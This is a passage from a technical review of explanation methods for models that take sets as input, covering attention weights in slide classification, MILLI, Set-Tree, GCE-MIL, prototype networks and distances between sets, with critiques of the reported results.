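The average on the standard task was between 0.75 and 0.80. The random points overlap, so even an ideal score for them would be only about 0.92. On the AND task, the averages were 0.59 for the points, 0.69 for the digits and 0.75 for the cells. Haab and colleagues call a configuration bad if at least 10% of its training runs score below 0.65. With points, all five configurations were bad on the AND task, compared with one of five on the standard task.

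Accuracy was a poor indicator of attention quality. On the standard task with points, every model reached 100% validation accuracy, but attention quality still varied by 0.74 between the best and worst runs within one configuration. The models with poor attention gave nearly uniform weights to most elements. Such weights can still solve the task, because φ can separate the populations before pooling, and ρ can then identify which are present from a plain average. Nothing in the training objective requires the attention weights to distinguish the populations.

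A low result in this test doesn't prove that the weights are wrong about which elements the model used. In the standard task a positive bag has about 125 key elements, and a model could classify it correctly without using most of them. Haab and colleagues compare the weights with the rule that generated the labels, but an accurate model may reach the same labels in a different way. Agreement with the rule matters to a pathologist who wants to find all the tumour on a slide, while someone auditing the model needs to know what the model used.

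Haab and colleagues recommend combining the attention of several models. For the AND task with points, this reduced the share of bad explanations from 69.3% with single models to 32.0% with 20 runs of one configuration and 15.3% with 20 runs from several configurations. In most of the other tasks, the share fell to zero. But the combined attention describes the whole ensemble, so a hospital that runs only one of the 20 models would still not know how that model reached its prediction.

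### Running the model on subsets of a bag

MILLI, the main method that Early and colleagues propose, works on any trained set model. It runs the model on many subsets of one bag and fits a linear approximation to the outputs, separately for each class:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if element i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient φᵢ is the element's score, and a negative score means that the element counts against the class.

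General methods such as LIME and SHAP fit the same kind of approximation, but they weight a subset only by its size. Early and colleagues object that size is a poor guide for bags, because dropping twenty irrelevant digits may change nothing while dropping one 8 changes the class. MILLI therefore first ranks the elements by their Single scores. It includes the top element in each sampled subset with probability α. Further down the ranking, the probability moves towards 1 − α at a rate set by a second parameter, β. Each subset's weight in the fit is the average of its members' probabilities.

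This worked very well for the digit bags. Early and colleagues scored each ranking with NDCG, which is higher when the truly relevant elements are nearer the top and has a maximum of 1. MILLI averaged 0.942 over four types of model, while the models' built-in scores averaged 0.630. For the attention model, MILLI reached 0.917 and the attention weights reached 0.750.

In tissue images of colon cancer, an image is positive if it contains at least one cell nucleus of a certain type, so the patches don't interact. Single scores alone reach 0.823, close to the simple Combined score at 0.827 and above MILLI at 0.786. One Removed reaches only 0.724 because about 27% of the patches in a bag are relevant, so other relevant patches remain after any one is deleted. The best way to sample subsets therefore depends on whether the elements interact or duplicate one another, which users often don't know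 when they ask for an explanation.

Early and colleagues also used a measure that needs no labels. They removed elements in order of importance, recorded how far the output fell, and compared this with random orders. On the digit bags, attention scored 0.002, against 0.181 for MILLI on the same model. Much of the gap may come from the measure, which averages over all four classes. If the outputs are class probabilities, they sum to 1, so any order that is the same for every class has an average effect of zero. The result confirms that attention doesn't show which class an element supports, but it is weak evidence that attention picks the wrong elements.

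MILLI takes interactions into account when it samples, but it still reports one number per element. Suppose each of two elements enters a subset with probability p. If both are required, an unweighted linear fit gives each a score of p. If either is enough, it gives each a score of 1 − p. A score of 0.3 could therefore mean that both are required (with p = 0.3) or that one is enough (with p = 0.7), so the score partly reflects the choice of sampling probability.

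### Models with readable scores

Another approach is to build the model so that its element scores are part of the computation. *Interpretable Set Functions* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) keeps the form of Deep Sets with a mean, but replaces the ordinary networks φ and ρ with parts that people can inspect. Each feature of an element first passes through a calibrator, a curve made of straight segments that is easy to plot. A lattice then combines the calibrated features by interpolating between values stored at the corners of a grid. With two features, if the corner values are 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, an element halfway along both features gets the average of the four values, 0.375.

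The parts can be made monotonic by requiring that values never fall from one point of a curve or grid to the next. Cotter and colleagues predicted a luxury company's product sales from customer reviews and constrained the model so that a higher star rating can never lower the prediction. This holds for every possible set of reviews, a guarantee that no heatmap provides. In the learned curves, one-star and two-star reviews counted as equally bad, and the main distinction was between five stars and everything lower. Reviews of under 25 words all counted as equally short.

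In the simplest version, φ turns each element into a single number. The model averages these numbers and passes the result through one curve, so a user can list the reviews with their scores and see which one dominates. On the sales data, this version had the lowest test error, 7,502 against 8,323 for Deep Sets. There were only 156 products to train on, and Deep Sets overfitted badly, with a training error of 562. With 500,000 search queries, both had a test accuracy of 0.643.

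Giving each element a single score limits what the model can express. In the monotonic version, a higher average score always means a higher output. Suppose this model should give a high output only for bags that contain both an 8 and a 9. A bag filled with whichever digit scores higher has an average at least as high as any mixture of the two, so the model can't give the mixture a higher output. The scores are easy to read partly because the model has no joint effects of this kind.

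Cotter and colleagues account for joint effects by scoring groups of elements. To predict a recipe's cuisine, they first list all groups of up to three ingredients that occur in at least five training recipes. They then describe a new recipe by the largest listed groups it contains, using smaller groups for the leftover ingredients. In one example, the model is used to predict whether a French recipe with six ingredients is Mexican. The recipe's groups are {salt, water, fennel bulb}, {salt, water, sugar} and {grapefruit juice}, with scores of −0.005, −0.156 and 0.075. The final output is −0.28, which correctly classifies the recipe as not Mexican. Grapefruit juice on its own suggests Mexican food, since 20% of the training recipes with it are Mexican, but only ten training recipes contain it, whereas 510 contain salt, water and sugar. The sixth ingredient, lemon olive oil, is in no listed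 group, so it gets no score.

A score for {salt, water, sugar} can capture information that three separate scores can't. But some recipes produce hundreds or thousands of groups, which makes the list of scores long. Also, a combination that is rare in the training data never gets a score.

Decision trees can also take sets as input. Hirsch and Gilad-Bachrach (2021) introduce Set-Tree, which bases each split on a summary of the whole set, in *Trees with Attention for Set Prediction Tasks*. According to the description of their software, *Set Tree*, earlier splits also define attention-sets, subsets of the input that later splits can test separately. For example, one split might test whether any drug on a patient's list has a dose above some threshold, and the next might test only the drugs that do. Counting how often each item enters an attention-set gives a score per item.

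Hirsch and Gilad-Bachrach report that Set-Tree consistently outperformed earlier tree methods, on problems from particle physics to the distances of galaxies, and often outperformed deep learning. The tree's sequence of splits can represent a joint condition, such as a high dose of one drug together with a low dose of another. Counting discards this sequence, so two drugs that the tree always examines together can end up with the same counts as two that it examines in separate branches. A count also doesn't show whether an item raised or lowered the prediction.

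### A heatmap that changes with the other images

What a photograph means can depend on the other photographs in its set. Chinello and Boracchi train their Convolutional Set Transformer to find the odd images in a set. In one set of portraits, most people are smiling and wearing hats, so a bareheaded person who isn't smiling is the anomaly. The same person might be normal in another set, so a fixed score for the picture would be wrong in one of the two.

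The network lets the images influence each other at every stage. Each layer applies the same convolution to every image, producing a stack of feature maps for each, and averages each map to a single number. These numbers form one vector per image. Attention across the set then computes a new vector for each image, and the layer adds each number in it to every position of the corresponding feature map before applying a nonlinear function. The other images in the set can therefore make the network more or less sensitive to a pattern, such as the brim of a hat, but within one layer this effect is the same at every position in the image.

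Because the feature maps keep their spatial layout, one can apply Grad-CAM, a standard method for image networks. It weights each feature map by its influence on the output and adds the weighted maps into a heatmap. Chinello and Boracchi point out that an image's heatmap changes with the set the image belongs to. In their portrait examples, the heatmaps highlight the regions that make an image anomalous, whereas those for a Set Transformer show nothing meaningful.

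This addresses elements whose meaning depends on the rest of the set. But a changed heatmap doesn't show which of the other images changed it. Finding out would require removing the other images one at a time or in groups, and the number of groups again grows exponentially.

Besides attention weights for slides, three earlier works contradict Chinello and Boracchi's September 2025 claim to have the first set architecture with demonstrated support for explanations. Cotter and colleagues published a set model with readable curves and element scores in May 2018. Set-Tree followed in July 2021 with explanations for single items, and MILLI, a method for explaining any trained bag model, in January 2022. Early and colleagues more carefully call their work one of the first comparisons of such methods. Chinello and Boracchi's Convolutional Set Transformer may still have been the first to show, at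 the level of image regions, how the other images in a set affect the prediction.

### Sufficient, necessary and recoverable evidence

*GCE-MIL* (May 2026) evaluates a selected group of patches by its effect on the prediction, instead of scoring each patch separately. It defines three criteria for a model f, a slide X and a selection S.

A selection S of patches from a slide X is sufficient if the model gives nearly the same output when it receives only those patches, |f(X_S) − f(X)| ≤ δₛ. It is necessary if removing them changes the output by at least a chosen amount, |f(X without S) − f(X)| ≥ δₙ. Recoverability applies to methods that learn a selection gradually, by giving each patch a gate πᵢ between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the model uses it during training. At the end, a threshold turns the gates into a list of selected patches. The gates are recoverable if the output for the gated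 slide differs from the output for the listed patches by at most δᵣ.

Sufficiency, necessity and recoverability don't imply one another. If a slide has two tumour regions and either is enough, each region is sufficient but not necessary. A patch that the model uses only together with its surroundings can be necessary but not sufficient. Gates that always pick the same stretch of irrelevant background are perfectly recoverable. A limit on the number of patches rules out the trivial choice of the whole slide. *GCE-MIL* presents necessity as a guard against that choice, but removing every patch would normally change the output too.

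The experiments cover nine slide models and nine datasets. Four datasets are classification tasks scored by Macro-F1, the average across classes of a measure of how completely and precisely the model finds each class. The other five predict survival and use the C-index, the share of patient pairs whose risks the model puts in the right order. Keeping only the patches with the highest attention lowers the average score by 0.078, while removing those patches lowers it by only 0.033. Keeping only random patches lowers it by 0.180, and removing random patches has almost no effect. *GCE-MIL* describes the loss of 0.078 as Macro-F1, although five of the nine datasets use the C-index.

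The drop of 0.078 is a fair objection to showing a pathologist a handful of top patches as the reason for a prediction. The small effect of removing those patches, however, may only mean that the slide contains plenty of other evidence. If so, no short list of patches is necessary for that model's prediction, and a better explanation method couldn't find one.

A separate test on BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides with seven classes, suggests that this is common. The test uses a trained attention model and counts a group of patches as sufficient if it preserves the predicted class and lowers its probability by at most 0.05. A recursive search for non-overlapping groups of eight patches found an average of 2.23 sufficient groups per slide. About half of the slides had at least three, and 72.67% had at least two. With groups of 32, only 29.00% had two or more, perhaps because each larger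 group uses up more of the informative patches.

Groups chosen by attention did almost as well in this search. With eight patches per group, 70.89% of slides had at least two sufficient groups, compared with 0.38% for random groups. So attention finds useful patches, but its groups preserved the prediction less closely, with an average drop of 0.077 compared with 0.018.

### How GCE-MIL selects patches

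*GCE-MIL* adds a patch selector to an existing slide model and trains the two together. The selector uses eight short descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation" or "mitotic activity", which a language-and-image model for pathology has turned into vectors. It compares each patch i with each description m to get a response rᵢₘ between 0 and 1. A small network then computes the gate πᵢ from the patch's vector and position on the slide. During training, the same raw score comes to give a gate closer to 0 or 1. For example, a raw score of 1 gives a gate of 0.73 at the start and 0.92 at the end.

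In slide models that use attention, the gates multiply the attention weights before these are rescaled to sum to 1. In other slide models, they multiply the patch vectors. The two methods can also be combined. A penalty on average gate values above 0.05 pushes the model to rely on about 5% of the slide.

To decide whether the selection covers a description, the selector uses a formula known as noisy-OR:

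vₘ = 1 − Π (1 − πᵢrᵢₘ),

where the product runs over all patches. If two fully selected patches each have a response of 0.8, the first brings coverage to 0.8 and the second brings it to only 0.96. A patch that matches a description not yet covered therefore adds more than another copy of the same tissue. For the final list, the method keeps every patch with a gate above 0.5 and then adds patches, best first, until all eight descriptions have a coverage of at least 0.95.

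This last rule is questionable because the list has to cover necrosis if it is among the eight descriptions, even when the slide contains none. With the published settings, a patch whose vector has zero similarity to a description gets a response of 0.23, and twelve such patches are enough to reach 0.95. Unless training pushes unrelated patches to negative similarities, the list can count as covering tissue that isn't there.

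Adding the selector raised Macro-F1 by 0.024 and the C-index by 0.014 on average, though some of the gains on single datasets were not statistically significant. Keeping only the selected patches raised the average score by 0.004, and removing them lowered it by 0.176. On BRACS, using 5% of patches in each case, the selection reached a Macro-F1 of 0.748, compared with 0.597 for the top-attended patches. The selections were also more stable between runs. Their overlap, measured as shared patches divided by all patches chosen in either run, was 0.606, compared with 0.329 for attention.

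*GCE-MIL* also compared the selected tissue with tumour outlines that experts drew on slides from another collection, CAMELYON-16. The Dice score, which is 1 for perfect overlap, rose from 0.421 to 0.547 for the standard attention model and from 0.103 to 0.398 for a transformer. This is the best evidence that the selector finds relevant tissue, since the outlines don't depend on any model's output.

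The large effect of removal is harder to interpret, because training has changed the model. The penalty trains it to rely on few patches, and where gates multiply the patch vectors, they shrink the unselected patches almost to zero. If the gates stay in place during the test, removing the selected patches leaves the model with very little input. In the BRACS experiments that add one component at a time, the limit on patches alone raised the effect of removal from 0.090 to 0.318, and adding the tissue descriptions later raised it by only 0.026. A hospital that wants to understand the model it already uses would get an explanation of a model that this training has changed.

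Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. Averaged over the nine datasets, the drop from removing the selected patches is 0.176 under one heading and 0.277 under another, although the definitions seem to describe the same test. An experiment on the tissue descriptions is also labelled as an average over nine datasets, but its four values for the full method are the same as those reported elsewhere for BRACS alone. These may be labelling errors, but they make it hard to tell how much the descriptions contribute.

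### Alternatives that a ranking can't show

Suppose that a slide has two tumour regions with four patches each, and that the model needs all four patches from at least one region to predict cancer. A ranking of the eight patches might alternate between the regions, so the top four would include two patches from each and wouldn't be sufficient for the prediction, even though either region alone would be. On another slide, the model might need all eight patches, but the ranking and scores could be exactly the same.

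The selector in *GCE-MIL* improves on this by testing a group as a whole, but it also returns only one list. If it selects both regions, the list contains eight patches and doesn't show that four of them could replace the other four.

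## What has to change before prototypes work on sets?

A list of important patches shows a pathologist where the evidence is, but not why that tissue counts as cancer. A prototype model adds a comparison with a known case. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives this as its main argument against relying on attention alone, which marks a region without showing what it resembles. But researchers developed prototype models for images, and some steps in these models depend on the layout of the pixels.

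### Whole images as prototypes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced the first version in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. An encoder compresses each image into a short vector. For handwritten digits, 784 pixels become 40 numbers. The model also stores 15 prototype vectors of the same length and computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each. It scores each digit with a weighted sum of the 15 distances, then converts the scores into probabilities.

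Negative weights are the easiest to understand. One prototype looks like an 8, and an image's distance from it has a weight of −20.45 in the score for "8", so images farther from the prototype lose more points for "8". Another prototype looks like a 2 but has negative weights for 2, 7 and 8 (−2.69, −4.82 and −4.14), so the three digits share it.

Readers can't interpret a vector of 40 numbers, so Li and colleagues train a decoder that turns such vectors back into pictures. Two extra terms in the training objective keep the prototypes meaningful. One pulls every prototype towards at least one training image, and the other pulls every training image towards at least one prototype. In a test with pictures of cars, leaving out the first term produced prototypes that didn't look like real images. On pictures of digits, the model reached 99.22% accuracy, compared with 99.23% for a similar network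 without prototypes.

According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. Comparing whole images is also coarse, since a bird's head may resemble one species and its wing another.

### ProtoPNet: parts of images as prototypes

Chen and colleagues' ProtoPNet compares parts of an image and needs no decoder. For a photograph of a bird, it works as follows.

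A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with one vector in each cell. Each of the 49 vectors describes a patch of the photograph. The model has ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch vector. It computes the squared distance d² between a prototype and every patch and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ),

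where ε is a small positive number that keeps the result finite. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 2.4 for a squared distance of 0.1, and only 0.7 for a squared distance of 1. The score therefore falls steeply as soon as the match stops being close.

For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. Each species' total is a weighted sum of these scores. In one example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototypical head of that species, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to a prototypical wing. If both weights are 1, these two parts add about 10.9 points to the total. Prototypes of other species start with a weight of −0.5, but a later stage of training pushes those weights towards zero, so the explanation is mostly evidence for a species instead of evidence against other species.

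Training also includes a step called projection, which replaces the decoder. While the network is learning, a prototype can be any vector. Projection then swaps it for the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same species, so the prototype corresponds exactly to a patch of a real photograph, which the model can display. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives a general reason to prefer real examples: they are plausible by definition, whereas generated ones often aren't.

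Projection changes the prototypes, so it could also change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the correct class leads the runner-up by a large enough margin. The required margin is 2m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, a number between 0 and 1, comes from the limits on how far the prototypes may move. For ten prototypes per class, this is always more than 13.8, which means the model must assign the correct class about a million times the probability of the next one. The theorem doesn't cover less confident predictions, so accuracy needs to be measured again after projection.

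The complete ProtoPNet model loses little accuracy compared with an ordinary network. With six base networks, its accuracy on cropped bird photographs ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. It was more accurate than the corresponding ordinary network in two cases and at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate in the others.

### Which steps need a grid?

The distances, the maximum and the weighted sum don't depend on the order of the patches. If the 49 patch vectors were shuffled, every prototype would still have the same best match and the prediction would stay the same. Once the patch vectors are computed, ProtoPNet already treats a photograph as a set of 49 elements.

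Other steps do rely on the grid. The convolutional network builds each patch vector from neighbouring pixels, which is why a single vector can represent a whole beak. To show where a prototype matched, ProtoPNet arranges the 49 similarities in their original positions and enlarges them into a heat map the size of the photograph. Later work found that this map doesn't always mark the region that produced the score. To display a prototype, the software crops the training photograph to the smallest rectangle containing the top 5% of values in its heat map.

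A set of job skills has no neighbouring elements, so a prototype can't be cropped from it like a patch from an image. This matters most when a prototype should represent several elements together, because there are many more groups to consider. A program can check all 36 two-by-two squares in a 7 × 7 grid, but a set of 49 elements contains 211,876 groups of four.

Varying set sizes also cause problems. Li and colleagues' decoder always outputs 784 pixels, but a decoder for job postings would first have to determine how many skills to output. A short prototype is also hard to compare with a long posting. A posting may contain all three of a prototype's skills and nine others, and those nine can dominate the posting's average vector.

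Another difficulty is that training moves prototypes in small steps, and there are no small steps between sets of skills. Ji and colleagues report that discrete prototypes are hard to train directly by gradient descent for this reason. With the skills in the order Python, SQL, Linux, the set {Python, SQL} is (1, 1, 0) and {Python, Linux} is (1, 0, 1). Their average, (1, 0.5, 0.5), doesn't correspond to any set, because a posting either asks for SQL or doesn't. Averaging is less of a problem for pictures. The car prototypes in Li and colleagues' test all had the same average colour but were still recognisable as cars. Projection can avoid the problem with sets by letting a prototype move freely as a vector during training and replacing it with a real set afterwards, but someone must then decide which sets are candidates.

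Finally, a set has no image on which to draw a heat map. One can colour the names in a list of skills, but neighbouring names aren't necessarily related, so the coloured regions don't form recognisable parts as they do in a photo of a bird. Printing the input's matching skills next to the prototype's skills is more useful.

Transferring ProtoPNet directly to sets made salary predictions from job postings less accurate. Ji and colleagues combined it with Deep Sets, and the root-mean-square error was between 5% and 8% higher than for plain Deep Sets on all four collections of postings. On the IT postings, for example, it was 4.503 compared with 4.271. They were comparing the adapted version with their own model, so they had no special incentive to tune it, but the loss of accuracy was consistent across the collections.

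Few researchers seem to have applied prototypes to sets. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on models with part prototypes. Of these, 42 dealt with images, and the review listed none under sets. The survey covers only selected venues and papers that cite ProtoPNet, so it could have missed some. Elhadri and colleagues also note that prototypes have no clear definition outside vision.

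### Sequences and graphs met similar problems

Sentences and event logs vary in length, as sets do. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces ProSeNet, a model for such data that uses a recurrent network to turn each sequence into one vector of fixed length and then compares this vector with learned prototypes. For a restaurant review that praises the pizza and complains about slow service, the two best prototypes have similarities of 0.69 and 0.30 and weights of 2.1 and 1.1 towards "negative". Together they add 0.69 · 2.1 + 0.30 · 1.1 = 1.78 to the score for that class.

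ProSeNet originally projects each prototype onto a complete training sequence. Since long sequences contain irrelevant words, Ming and colleagues also want to project onto shorter ones made by deleting words. A review with 24 words has about 16.8 million of these. Instead of checking them all, they use beam search, which starts with the three nearest reviews, deletes one word from each in every possible way, keeps the three best results, and repeats. For reviews of this length, this takes fewer than 900 comparisons after the three starting reviews are found. The average prototype shrank from 20.1 to 15.1 words for reviews and from 274.5 to 130.7 amino acids for proteins, with no significant change in accuracy. But the search is greedy, so it may miss an improvement that requires deleting two words together if deleting either one alone makes the match worse.

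Molecules and other graphs pose the same difficulty with parts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, call it unrealistic to list every subgraph that a prototype could project onto. Their search starts from a complete training graph and removes outer nodes one at a time, favoring removals that led to good matches. It considers only small, connected subgraphs. To explain a new prediction, a second version of the model uses a small network to choose the edges that best match each prototype, up to a fixed budget, so computation grows with the number of edges rather than exponentially.

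Both methods carry over to sets only in part. One can delete skills from a posting just as one deletes words from a review. However, Zhang and colleagues can rule out most pieces of a molecule because they aren't connected. A plain set has no connections, so every subset remains a candidate unless the designer adds a rule about which elements belong together.

### How far apart are two sets?

Whatever the prototypes are, the model needs a way to compare them with the input. The simplest is to count shared elements. The Jaccard similarity is

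J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of elements in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The sets {C, Linux} and {C++, Linux} share one of three skills, so their similarity is 1/3. Replacing C++ with "Poetry" gives 1/3 as well, even though C and C++ are closely related programming languages. *Metrics Based on Average Distance Between Sets* (2011) makes the general objection that such a measure is inadequate when each element has a meaning of its own. For continuous data it can be useless. *On the Definiteness of Earth Mover's Distance* (2015) gives the example of a set of points and a slightly shifted copy, which may have no point in common.

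Comparing embeddings, the vectors that a network has learned for the elements, avoids this. Poché and colleagues stress that the choice of space also matters for explanation, because distances between raw inputs mostly describe the data, while distances between a network's internal vectors can also reflect the model. Suppose that C has the vector (1, 0), C++ has (0.9, 0.1) and Linux has (0, 1). Mean pooling gives (0.5, 0.5) for {C, Linux} and (0.45, 0.55) for {C++, Linux}. These are only 0.07 apart, so the model treats the postings as nearly the same. Mean pooling takes very little computation because it reduces each set to a single vector before the comparison.

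But pooling can also erase a real difference between sets. The sets {(1, 0), (0, 1)} and {(0.5, 0.5)} have the same mean, (0.5, 0.5). The first might be a job that requires both a designer's and a programmer's skill, and the second a job that requires one skill halfway between. With mean pooling, the distance between them is zero, so a prototype model could present one as a perfect match for the other. Sum pooling distinguishes this pair, since the sums are (1, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), but it can't distinguish {(1, 0), (0, 1)} from {(1, 1)}. Training may produce element vectors that avoid such collisions, but the distance itself doesn't prevent them.

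Other measures compare the elements before anything is pooled. The Hausdorff distance finds, for every element of either set, the nearest element of the other set, and takes the largest of these distances. In one direction, *Set Cross Entropy* (2018) writes it as

H(X, Y) = max over x in X of ( min over y in Y of d(x, y) ),

and the full distance is the larger of H(X, Y) and H(Y, X). The Chamfer distance replaces the maximum with an average, and one can add up the two directions.

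Optimal transport, also called the earth mover's distance, compares sets as if they were piles of earth. *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?* (2020) explains the cost of a move as the mass times the distance. If X has m elements and Y has n, each element of X starts with a mass of 1/m and each element of Y must end up with 1/n. The distance is the lowest total cost,

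min Σ Tᵢⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where Tᵢⱼ is the mass that moves from xᵢ to yⱼ. To turn {(1, 0), (0, 1)} into {(0.5, 0.5)}, half of the mass moves from each point to the middle. Each half travels 0.71, so the total cost is 0.71 and the two sets are clearly different.

Hausdorff and Chamfer distances also distinguish this pair. They differ from optimal transport in how they treat unusual elements and proportions, which matters for tissue slides. Suppose every normal patch has the value 0 and every tumour patch has the value 10. In the fourth column of the table, one slide has 100 normal patches and the other has 99 normal patches and one tumour patch. In the last column, one slide has 99 normal patches and one tumour patch, and the other has one normal patch and 99 tumour patches.

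| Distance | {C, Linux} and {C++, Linux} | {(1, 0), (0, 1)} and {(0.5, 0.5)} | One tumour patch or none | 1% tumour or 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between means | 0.07 | 0 | 0.1 | 9.8 |
| Hausdorff | 0.14 | 0.71 | 10 | 0 |
| Chamfer, both directions added | 0.14 | 1.41 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Optimal transport | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.1 | 9.8 |

*Multiple Instance Learning with the Optimal Sub-Pattern Assignment Metric* (2017) criticises the Hausdorff distance for penalising outliers heavily and for being relatively insensitive to differences in the number of elements. Sensitivity to outliers is an advantage if a single tumour patch makes a slide positive, but a speck of dust could increase the distance just as much. If the task is to estimate how much of the tissue is tumour, a distance of 0 between a slide with 1% tumour and one with 99% is plainly wrong.

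Another drawback of the Chamfer distance is that it isn't a metric. It violates the triangle inequality, which requires a detour to be at least as long as the direct route. For example, the distance from {0} to {0, 1} is 0.5, and so is the distance from {0, 1} to {1}, but the distance from {0} to {1} is 2. A metric would guarantee that two inputs within a distance r of the same prototype are at most 2r apart. Without that guarantee, both inputs can be close to the prototype and still be very different from each other.

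Optimal transport doesn't have this problem, but it compares only proportions, so a collection is at distance zero from a copy with every element duplicated. *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks* (2025) therefore classifies it as a metric for sets of vectors but only a pseudometric for collections with repeats, meaning that different collections can be at distance zero. *On the Definiteness of Earth Mover's Distance* keeps the original masses and sends the excess of the larger set to a fixed extra point, so a difference in size increases the distance.

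The plan T is the best feature of optimal transport for explanations because it shows which elements were matched. In the skills example, it moves C to C++ and leaves Linux in place. A distance between pooled vectors provides no such pairing. However, all three element-wise measures require a lot of computation because they use the distance between every element of one set and every element of the other. Two slides with 10,000 patches each have 100 million such pairs.

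*Rep the Set* (2019) had already introduced RepSet, a network built around this kind of matching. RepSet learns several "hidden sets" of vectors, finds the best assignment between the input's elements and those of each hidden set, and feeds the resulting scores into an ordinary network. According to Jurewicz and Derczynski, the matching step limits its use on larger sets, and a relaxed version drops one of the matching constraints to reduce computation. The hidden sets closely resemble prototypes, but their elements are freely trained vectors that aren't projected onto real examples, and the network after the matching makes it hard to see how each score affects the prediction.

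Mohammadi and colleagues compare sets of photographs by the angles between the spaces that each set's image vectors span.

### One element, a subset or a whole set

A designer also has to decide what a prototype represents. The choice determines which distance makes sense and what a reader can learn.

If a prototype represents one element, the model can work almost exactly like ProtoPNet after its convolutional layers. It compares every element with every prototype and keeps the best match for each prototype. For slides, the reader sees a patch next to a typical tumour patch, which is informative because a patch has visible content. A prototype for a single skill, such as "C++", is much less informative because it shows little more than that the posting lists C++ or something similar.

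A weighted sum of such matches also can't represent a bonus for having two skills together, such as the 6 that a and b jointly add in the earlier salary example. Single-element prototypes can only divide the 6 between a and b, as Shapley values do.

A prototype for the subset {a, b} can give the pair its own weight. Suppose the skills a, b and c have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the model adds them up, so the prototype is (1, 1, 0). With ProtoPNet's similarity formula, the input {a, b} scores 9.2 and {a} alone scores only 0.7, so the steep logarithm nearly requires both skills to be present. But {a, b, c} also scores only 0.7, because an extra skill moves the sum as far from the prototype as a missing one. The model must therefore pick out {a, b} before comparing it, which brings back the search through subsets. Ji and colleagues' LGDESetNet picks out subsets with a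 trained selector instead of a search. The reader sees which combination in the posting matched which typical combination, and how much that match contributed to the prediction.

If a prototype represents a whole set, no selection is necessary. The explanation is a comparable case, such as an earlier posting with a similar list of skills or another person's collection of photographs. A whole set also preserves its proportions, so a slide that is mostly tumour can have a different prototype from one with a few tumour cells. But the reader learns only that the two sets are alike overall. A reader can compare two postings with six skills each by eye, but to compare two slides of 10,000 patches each, they need a matching, such as a transport plan, reduced to a few pairs that a person can check.

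## How can a model learn prototypes that are themselves sets?

Ji and colleagues designed LGDESetNet (Local-Global Subset DisEntangling Set Network) to predict salaries from skills. Its prototypes are combinations of skills. For each job posting, the model picks out four subsets of the listed skills and compares them with 64 prototypes. Each prototype has a salary value, and the prediction is an average of these values, weighted toward better matches. One prototype consists of "Frontend Development", "Framework", "JavaScript", "HTML", "CSS" and "PHP". In the model's name, "local" refers to the subsets, which explain a single posting, and "global" refers to the prototypes, which are the same for all postings.

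### Scoring skills instead of subsets

A posting with 12 skills has 4,096 subsets. Instead of searching them all, LGDESetNet scores each skill once for each of the four subsets it builds, which takes 48 scores.

The scores come from a form of attention. The model stores a learned vector for every skill in the universe and pools the vectors of the posting's skills into one. For each of the four subsets, it then computes a query from the pooled vector and a key from each skill's own vector. A skill's score is

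e = (q · k) / √d,

where q is the query, k is the skill's key and d is the number of coordinates in each. The higher the score, the more likely the skill is to enter the subset. Since the query depends on the whole posting, "Python" can enter a subset in one posting and stay out in another.

This takes little computation, but a skill's score doesn't depend on which other skills are in the subset. The model therefore never compares {Python, SQL} with {Python, Linux}, as a search would. If a posting listed only the selected skills, the model might not select the same ones again, because a different pooled vector gives a different query.

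The model still has to turn each score into a yes or a no, and gradient descent can't train a hard cut-off. A tiny change in a score usually changes nothing, while at the cut-off it suddenly adds or removes a whole skill. LGDESetNet gets around this with a technique called Gumbel-Sigmoid, which Geng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Selective Mechanism Improve Self-Attention Networks?*, used for language networks that attend to only some of the words in a sentence. Nobody has labels for the words that such a network should select, so the selection has to improve through the final prediction alone. The technique replaces the cut-off with a noisy gate:

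gate = sigmoid( (e + G − G′) / τ ).

The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. G and G′ are random numbers of the form −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The temperature τ controls how close the gate's values are to 0 or 1.

Suppose a skill has a score of 1. If the noise G − G′ is −0.5, the gate is 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99 at a temperature of 0.1. If the noise is −2, the gate is 0.27 at the higher temperature and 0.00005 at the lower one. At low temperatures the gate is usually close to 0 or 1, and with this score it is above one half 73% of the time. LGDESetNet lowers the temperature gradually during training. The gate is always a smooth function of the score, so gradient descent can adjust the score, and the noise makes the model try some skills it would otherwise leave out. After training, Geng and colleagues drop the noise and keep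 every element with a positive score.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards random selections that happen to work well. On English-to-German translation, it reached a quality score of 27.90, compared with 28.50 for the gates. *SMILE* (2026), a model for medical diagnosis, uses Gumbel-Softmax, a method closely related to the gates, to pick a fixed number of informative elements from an image, a graph or a 3D scan. LGDESetNet instead lets the size of each subset vary.

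Ji and colleagues prove that their model is permutation invariant. The proof uses a separate query for each skill, although the model they describe has one query per subset. The result still holds for that model. The pooled vector and the query don't depend on the order of the skills, so each skill's score depends only on its own key, and the selected skills are then pooled again. When the noise is on, however, the model can select different subsets from the same posting in two runs.

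Some postings also state a level for each skill. "Algorithms (Specialist)" should count for more than "Algorithms (Understand)", so the model turns the level into a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the skill's vector by it before pooling the subset.

### Which skills belong together?

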